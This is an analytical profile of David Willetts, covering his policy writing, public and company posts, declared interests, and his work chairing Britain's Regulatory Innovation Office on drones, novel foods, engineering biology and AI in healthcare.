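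His position on pensions had moved further. The Policy Unit had wanted individual pensions to replace employers' schemes. By 2018 many of those schemes had closed to new members, and the Commission listed this among the main risks facing the young. It calculated that if investment returns were one percentage point lower each year, men born in the mid-1980s would have 8 per cent less to live on in retirement. Under the old schemes the employer would have covered the shortfall. The shared-risk pensions the Commission proposed would restore some of that protection.

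### Writing on universities, science and industry

The publication list on David Willetts's website shows how much his subjects changed after he became a minister. It has more than 60 titles from before 2010, and the largest group, over 20, is about health care, benefits or pensions. Of the 14 titles since the start of 2013, the year of *Eight Great Technologies*, 12 are about universities, science or industry.

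The longest of these is *A University Education* (2017), a defence of universities and their expansion. Willetts argues partly from history. For centuries England had only two universities because Oxford and Cambridge suppressed any new ones, while dozens opened elsewhere in Europe. He often points out that Northampton got its university in 2005, 740 years after its first attempt. On this view, the recent growth in student numbers makes up for a long shortage that Oxford and Cambridge created. The history is a good answer to people who think England has always had the right number of universities, but it cannot show how many people should go to university now, which depends on what they gain from a degree and what else they could do.

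He returned to that question in *Are Universities Worth It?* (January 2025), a review for King's College London of the evidence and policy options. The title of an earlier pamphlet, *Boosting Higher Education While Cutting Public Spending* (2021), could also describe his student loan reforms.

His other papers continue his work as science minister. *The Road to 2.4%* (December 2019) takes its name from the government's target of raising national spending on research and development to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027. *How To Do Industrial Strategy* (April 2025) is a guide for the people who have to carry out such a strategy.

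### Speeches in the Lords

Willetts has used the Lords to press practical points about how government handles technology. Parallel Parliament's *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report)* (2025) reproduces several of his speeches. In November 2023 he complained that the Treasury applied the same spending rules to innovation as to building a bypass. He argued that officials should try to reduce risk when building a bypass, but that the state gets involved in new technology because it can bear risks that others will not. He contrasted Britain with the United States, where an inventor with only a prototype had told him that the Department of Defense had already bought the first 10,000.

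He also told peers that a new technology does not always need a new law. Creating a biological weapon is already a crime, for example, whether or not the criminal uses AI. But he thought well-designed rules could attract business, and cited Britain's space-launch regulations.

A year later he took up the VAT on cell and gene therapies. The tax authority had classed some of them as "work on goods", reasoning that cells leave the patient's body and later return, like a car serviced at a garage. The health service therefore paid 20 per cent VAT on some treatments and none on others. Willetts wanted a zero rate for all.

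Willetts has also kept up his older interests. Parallel Parliament's *Information between 17th November 2025* (2026) lists three of his speeches from that winter, and the longest by far was on a pensions bill.

### Universities, public bodies and companies

In March 2025 the chair of the Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee congratulated Willetts on yet another appointment and added, "I do not see how you have time". These are some of his main posts since 2015:

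| Kind | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Visiting professor, King's College London | since 2015 |
| Academic | Chancellor, University of Leicester | 2018–2023 |
| Science | Chair, Sanger Institute (genetics research) | 2017–2019 |
| Science | Board member, UK Research and Innovation | 2017–November 2023 |
| Science | Chair, UK Space Agency | April 2022–March 2026 |
| Science | Chair, Foundation for Science and Technology | in post April 2026 |
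| Company | Director, Darktrace (cyber security) | until October 2024 |
| Company | Co-chair, SynBioVen (investment in synthetic biology) | in post March 2026 |
| Company | Director, Tekcapital (technology investment) | in post March 2026 |

He has also chaired the British Science Association, which promotes public interest in science. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Lord David Willetts PC HonFREng FRS FMedSci* lists him as a board member of the satellite manufacturer Surrey Satellite Technology.

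Willetts almost certainly left the board of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most government research funding, in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025) gives November 2024, but he told the Lords on 14 November 2023 that he had served on the board "until last week", and his website also gives 2023.

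Several biographies still call him chair of the UK Space Agency, which runs Britain's civil space programme. The agency's register of interests listed him in that post on 12 March 2026. The agency closed as a separate body on 31 March, when the science department absorbed it, and its board served only until then. The government said the merger would cut costs and duplication. Simeon Barber, a space scientist at the Open University, told BBC News that it would cause disruption at first and that Britain would lose ground to competitors in the long run.

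### Declared interests

Willetts has therefore often spoken about fields in which he holds a post. On 28 April 2025 the Lords debated a report on engineering biology, the design of living cells and organisms for practical use. He began by declaring that he was co-chair of SynBioVen, which invests in engineering biology companies, and the new chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office, which was working on rules for the field. That September, in a debate on a space bill, he declared his posts at the Space Agency and the Regulatory Innovation Office.

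The House of Lords code requires Willetts, like other peers, to register his interests and declare the relevant ones when he speaks. As a public appointee, he also comes under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. He must tell the department about any private interest, his own or a close relative's, that might conflict, or appear to conflict, with his public duties.

Declaring an interest does not stop someone from taking a decision that benefits their own company, so Willetts agreed further safeguards with the department, which published them on 2 May 2025. He had to withdraw from discussions and decisions related to his financial interests, leave SynBioVen's investment committee and take no part in investment decisions at technology companies he was involved with. Officials would review his interests with him every quarter, and the department would publish updates on his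 activities. He also disclosed that SatixFy, a satellite communications company where he was a director, had received money from the department or its agencies, though none since 2023. He had left SatixFy's board by March 2026.

The agreement is stricter about individual companies than about whole industries. A rule that makes it easier to sell synthetic biology products could help every company in SynBioVen's portfolio without anyone mentioning SynBioVen. Willetts decides case by case whether his interests might affect his judgement and, if he believes they might, withdraws from discussions with regulators and other departments. If he were kept out of engineering biology altogether, the office would lose the advice of a chair who knows the field well. Nothing in the published record suggests that he has broken the rules or used a public post to help a company.

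## Chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office since 2025

Labour promised a Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) in its 2024 manifesto, arguing that regulators were "ill-equipped" for new technologies that cut across industries. It set up the office that October inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in March 2025 ministers made Willetts its first chair. Computer Weekly's *David Willetts to chair Regulatory Innovation Office* reported that the office absorbed the Regulatory Horizons Council, a panel of experts on new technologies, and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which gives regulators grants for experiments. Both dated from Conservative governments.

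Ministers do not seem to have explained why they chose a Conservative. They called Willetts a "Former Science Minister" in the announcement, which his website carries as *Lord Willetts appointed as Chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office*. His party was probably less of an obstacle than it looks. Patrick Vallance, the Labour minister who set up the office, had written to the Conservative chancellor about similar problems in 2023, when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. The office also has no power to give orders, so it needs a chair who knows how departments work. George Freeman called Willetts a "Whitehall warrior" when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in July 2026.

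### How the office works

RIO had about 25 staff in February 2026 and just over 30 in July. It cannot instruct regulators. Willetts told MPs that it used a "sharpened carrot", a phrase he credited to a former Chief Whip.

RIO offers regulators money as an incentive, though not much. This year the Regulators' Pioneer Fund has about £8 million, and a second fund, for regulators' use of AI, has about £4 million. Vallance has promised £70 million over the government's current spending period, which Willetts expects to distribute mainly through the same two funds. The grants can also help protect a regulator from legal challenge. At *Regulators and growth* (2026), a hearing of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, Willetts said the Food Standards Agency (FSA) had told him that RIO's support for one group of products would make it harder for other food companies to challenge the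 agency for not putting them first. The agency's reasoning was that RIO had chosen the priority and helped to pay for it.

Each regulator has a sponsoring department, whose minister writes to the regulator about its priorities. Willetts thinks these "steer letters" are too often long lists of nice things, and wants ministers to use them to press the case for new technology. He praised the Department for Transport's 2026 letter to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which was firmer than any before it on drones and space launch. Most of RIO's work is more detailed. It brings start-ups and regulators into one room to go through the rules, sometimes down to the meaning of a single sentence in a schedule.

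Vallance gave the office four priorities at the start, and ministers had added two more by February 2026:

| Priority | Since | An obstacle RIO has worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | October 2024 | Each operator could fly only one drone at a time |
| AI in healthcare | October 2024 | Developers could not tell when software became a medical device |
| Engineering biology | October 2024 | Approval of the most innovative foods took five years |
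| Space | October 2024 | The CAA licensed every launch separately |
| Robotics | early 2026 | Manufacturers believed that factory robots had to work in cages |
| Defence and civil technology | early 2026 | Safety rules for uncrewed boats assumed there was a crew |

Willetts no longer takes part in the office's work on space. After leaving the UK Space Agency he became chair of SaxaVord, a British launch site, and launch rules affect the site. He was right to withdraw, but the office now works on one of its founding priorities without its chair.

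### The argument of *Regulation and innovation*

In *Regulation and innovation* (2026), a paper for King's College London, Willetts sets out the thinking behind this work. He describes the paper as his personal view, not government policy.

Willetts begins with Britain's weak growth since the 2008 financial crisis, which he explains using an argument from the political economist Mancur Olson. In a settled democracy, people form groups to protect what they have, so a reform that helps everyone a little and hurts a few people a lot meets determined opposition from those few. Regulation gives these groups a way to resist, and delay can be enough. Willetts says "there is nothing worse than a slow no". An established company can keep selling its old product while it waits years for a decision, but a start-up may run out of money first.

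This argument is more persuasive than some of the figures he cites for it. He cites an estimate that regulation cut American growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2012, and points out that British Columbia overtook Canada's average growth rate after a bold programme of deregulation. Neither figure isolates the effect of delay, and a province's growth depends on many things besides regulation. The consultancy Frontier Economics came closer to his point in a 2012 review for the government, which found that rules on product markets did the most harm to growth, because they keep new firms out, while environmental rules could encourage innovation.

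Willetts argues that the obstacle to innovation is often custom rather than law, because regulators fall into habits when they apply broadly worded rules, and companies come to believe in rules that do not exist. Many manufacturers wrongly think the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, requires them to keep robots in cages away from staff. The HSE asks companies to prove that a machine is safe but gives them little guidance on how, so they pass around folk wisdom about what will get approval. These companies would benefit from clearer guidance rather than from the repeal of laws, which is what deregulators usually seek.

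Sometimes the law itself is the problem, as with delivery robots. The Highways Act 1835 bans carriages from pavements, and no court has decided whether a delivery robot counts as a carriage. Milton Keynes uses the robots anyway, helped by strips of private land beside its roads, but lawyers warn investors that this might not work in other towns.

Willetts also supports regulating the uses of a technology instead of the technology as a whole. A gene that makes cells glow, for example, could help doctors with a diagnosis or light up a pot plant, and these uses need different rules. The disadvantage is that a start-up may face several regulators, or not know which one to contact. Britain's engineering biology regulators have therefore formed a network with a single website and a "no wrong door" approach, so a company that goes to the wrong regulator is directed to the right one.

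A network does not solve the problem of who weighs the benefits. The CAA looks after airspace, so it considers the small risk that a drone will hit an aircraft. It is not responsible for people who fall while inspecting roofs and pylons, a job that drones could do. Falls from height killed 50 workers in 2023–24, about a third of all deaths at work. Very strict rules in the air could therefore leave more people dead overall. (Willetts muddles the vocabulary here by defining hazard as "risk times dose". Safety specialists do it the other way round: a hazard is anything that could cause harm, and the risk depends on people's exposure to it.)

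Willetts thinks a super-regulator with the power to overrule the others, which some people want, would add another stage to the process and weaken existing regulators. He would prefer a group of ministers from the departments that stand to gain from a technology, together with the Treasury, to weigh the risks and benefits and send regulators a letter of instruction. The letter would also protect officials if something went wrong.

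Peers were not entirely convinced. Dianne Hayter, who chaired the Lords hearing and had sat on a financial consumer panel at the time of the 2008 crash, worried that a greater appetite for risk would harm consumers, patients and workers. She also asked whether steer letters might undermine regulators' independence. Dido Harding pointed out that ministers often find it convenient to leave responsibility with the regulator.

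Willetts replied that highly specific decisions should stay with regulators, and that the technologies he deals with often reduce risk overall. This is a good answer for pylons, where the dangers are fairly easy to compare, but a weaker one for technologies whose dangers nobody has measured yet. Harding's objection is harder to answer, because Willetts's system would need politicians to stop handing difficult decisions to outsiders, a habit he complains about in the paper.

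### Slug pellets and novel foods

One start-up wanted to use drones to spread slug pellets over fields. The Civil Aviation Authority approved the flights, but the company then expected a separate assessment by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), because dropping pellets from a drone was a new way of distributing them. The assessment would have checked that the pellets worked, which was already known, and the delay would have made the company miss the autumn planting season and lose a year's revenue. RIO brought the company and the regulators together and asked whether the second assessment was necessary. The HSE confirmed that it was not, and the company could go ahead.

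Willetts uses the case to argue that regulators should assess a product at the same time instead of one after another. The case is better evidence for his point about custom, because simultaneous assessment would have saved the company some time, but the company needed somebody to tell it that it could skip the second stage. The case also shows the limits of such a small office, because a company with the same problem that never contacts RIO may give up.

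Novel foods are harder because they do need a safety assessment. The most innovative include meat grown from animal cells and ingredients made by microbes through precision fermentation. Approval takes about five years. The FSA has been busy setting up a British system of food regulation since Brexit, and has had little capacity left for products not yet on sale.

In March 2025 the FSA and its Scottish counterpart launched a regulatory sandbox with funding from RIO. Willetts gives the sum as £3 million in the paper, but told peers it was about £1.5 million. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms test new products without immediately meeting all the usual rules. In this one, the regulators work through real products with the companies that make them. Willetts wants the regulators to change how they interpret the rules as they go, not just write a report at the end. The aim is to cut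 approval time to two and a half years by 2027.

Companies in most sandboxes still have to follow most of the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority has a special power to suspend some legal requirements, but other regulators can do much less. The government plans to give these other regulators more freedom in a Regulation for Growth Bill. Parliament also causes delays. Willetts told the Industry and Regulators Committee that, in his personal view, its process for novel foods is "quite demanding", and RIO cannot shorten it.

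By July 2026 the number of businesses applying to introduce new foods had nearly doubled since the target was announced. This suggests that companies believe the target will be met, but more applications also mean more work for the FSA. Approval times in 2027 will show whether the FSA can meet it.

### Artificial intelligence in medicine and regulation

Some GPs now use software that listens to a consultation and turns it into a letter to a hospital consultant. It is unclear which of these tools count as medical devices. In June 2025 NHS England warned that even software that only summarises was a Class 1 device, which would bring it under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Willetts wrote that this was "not quite the MHRA's approach". It is hard to say where summarising ends and medical decisions begin, because a summary that leaves out a symptom could change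 a diagnosis.

A commission under Alastair Denniston, a member of the Regulatory Horizons Council, has been advising the MHRA on AI in healthcare since September 2025. In January 2026 Willetts expected its report within six months, and in July he told MPs it was due very soon.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who used to work on AI regulation in healthcare, was more worried about what happens after a hospital buys the software. Updates and the ways staff use it change it, so a tool that was safe at first may not stay safe. She asked what RIO was doing about this with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services. Willetts accepted that the office had concentrated much more on the MHRA. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then asked whose data had trained the models the NHS uses. Willetts did not know, and offered to check whether RIO had been involved.

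He has more to say about how regulators could use AI themselves, and complains of "insufficient attention to AI for regulation". A model could analyse the large body of rules and past decisions to tell a start-up which regulators it needs and what they are likely to ask for. But the documents are not yet all machine-readable, and decisions on individual products, which would make the advice much more precise, are often commercially confidential. It is also unsettled whether the model's answer would be guidance or a decision. Willetts told peers that it was probably guidance. It would have to be reliable, because a model that misread the rules could spread false beliefs about them, like the one about the robot cage.

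RIO has given about £800,000 to a forum of four digital regulators for a searchable library of their rules. It has put another £500,000 into projects such as a tool that Ofgem, the energy regulator, hopes will speed up approvals for clean energy.

At the two hearings, Willetts discussed the risks of particular uses of AI. He told MPs that elderly people could become psychologically dependent on care robots, and asked what the financial regulator would do if someone programmed the robots to sell them financial products. He found the law's requirements for a human decision "rather randomly distributed", and thought it important to work out where machines can safely act alone. He expects some accidents with self-driving cars, but wants regulators to compare them with human drivers, not with perfection. Neither committee asked him about dangers from the most advanced AI models, so his views on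 those are not clear from the hearings.

### The missing measures

Onwurah had worked on the plans for RIO in opposition, so she was a sympathetic critic. On 14 July 2026 she asked Willetts how he measured RIO's performance. He replied that it had "no published metrics" of its own, only the measures for the whole regulatory system in the government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). He said RIO did track its work with individual regulators, gave novel foods as an example, and offered to send the committee its benchmarks for drones and other areas. *Lack of metrics for the UK's Regulatory Innovation Office criticized by lawmakers* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the exchange the next day.

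In the report on its first year, the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) said it had worked with over 150 businesses and over 40 regulators. These figures measure activity rather than results. Willetts can reasonably be defended on this point, because RIO works through other organisations, which deserve at least part of the credit for any improvement, and a target for the number of obstacles removed would encourage it to pick easy ones. But RIO could still publish a list of the problems that companies had brought to it, with what happened to each and how long it took.

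Drone policy would look much more successful if judged by the number of approvals than by the number of hospitals that use drones. The CAA has given its first permanent approval for a service that flies beyond the operator's sight, and has let one operator control four drones. Amazon delivers to customers by drone from Darlington. But Apian, which flies blood samples in London, needs a fresh clearance to do basically the same thing for another part of the NHS, and Willetts admitted he was frustrated that the service had not spread.

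John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former Labour minister, want measurement on a much larger scale in *Taming Leviathan* (2026), which King's College London published in October. They argue that departments are under constant pressure to regulate but do not pay for it from their own budgets, so rules pile up.

The government already aims to cut the administrative costs of regulation (the costs of proving compliance, such as paperwork) by 25 per cent. Kingman and Vadera would also measure policy costs, the costs of doing what the rules require, such as installing fire doors. They want the government to publish a baseline within 12 months and, at a minimum, to hold the total flat across this Parliament, starting from July 2024, so that savings on existing rules would have to offset the costs of new ones.

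A limit on total costs would make departments think harder before adding rules, and RIO has no power to make them do so. But the limit could easily miss the problems that Willetts works on. A drone service that never starts has no compliance costs, and the total cost of HSE rules would not include a cage that the HSE never required. The government probably needs both the limit and RIO.

### After the science department

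A week after the July hearing, the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex (2026) reported that science and innovation would move to the business department, AI policy to the Cabinet Office and online safety to the culture ministry. According to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Jonathan Reynolds would lead the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government argued in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that technology is the foundation of all industry, not a separate sector. The Institute for Government thought the old department had made sense. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that, two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking where the department's staff would go.

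RIO seems to have moved to the business department with the rest of science and innovation. Willetts probably still chairs it. An undated speaker page for a Sifted summit lists him as chair of RIO in the new department, so the page must be later than the July announcement.

The move has both advantages and disadvantages by Willetts's own reasoning. In January he defended RIO's place in the science department because the government's technology experts worked there. He also took seriously the risk that established businesses might capture regulatory policy, and thought a focus on disruptive technology gave some protection against it. That focus may be harder to keep in a department that also has to look after established businesses. But the old business department led on regulation, and he had told MPs he wanted to work more closely with it.

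John Healey, the chancellor, restored the Better Regulation Executive at the October Budget. In November the government appointed William Sargent, co-founder of the visual effects company Framestore, to chair it, as he had from 2005 to 2009. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) describes the executive as a joint unit of the Treasury and the prime minister's office. It oversees the 25 per cent cut in administrative costs, which the Treasury values at £5.6 billion a year. The government says it has already achieved more than £2 billion of this. Kingman and Vadera got the new executive with an external chair that they had called for, but its target excludes the policy costs they most wanted to control.

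Sargent's main task is to reduce paperwork for businesses in general, while Willetts looks for ways to get new products approved. Sargent has more support at the centre of government. He attended Cabinet in November, when ministers asked each department for commitments. A group of ministers that includes the chancellor and the business secretary oversees his work. This group is the closest so far to the ministerial group that Willetts proposed in January, although its purpose is to cut administrative costs, not to decide how much risk the public should accept from a new technology.
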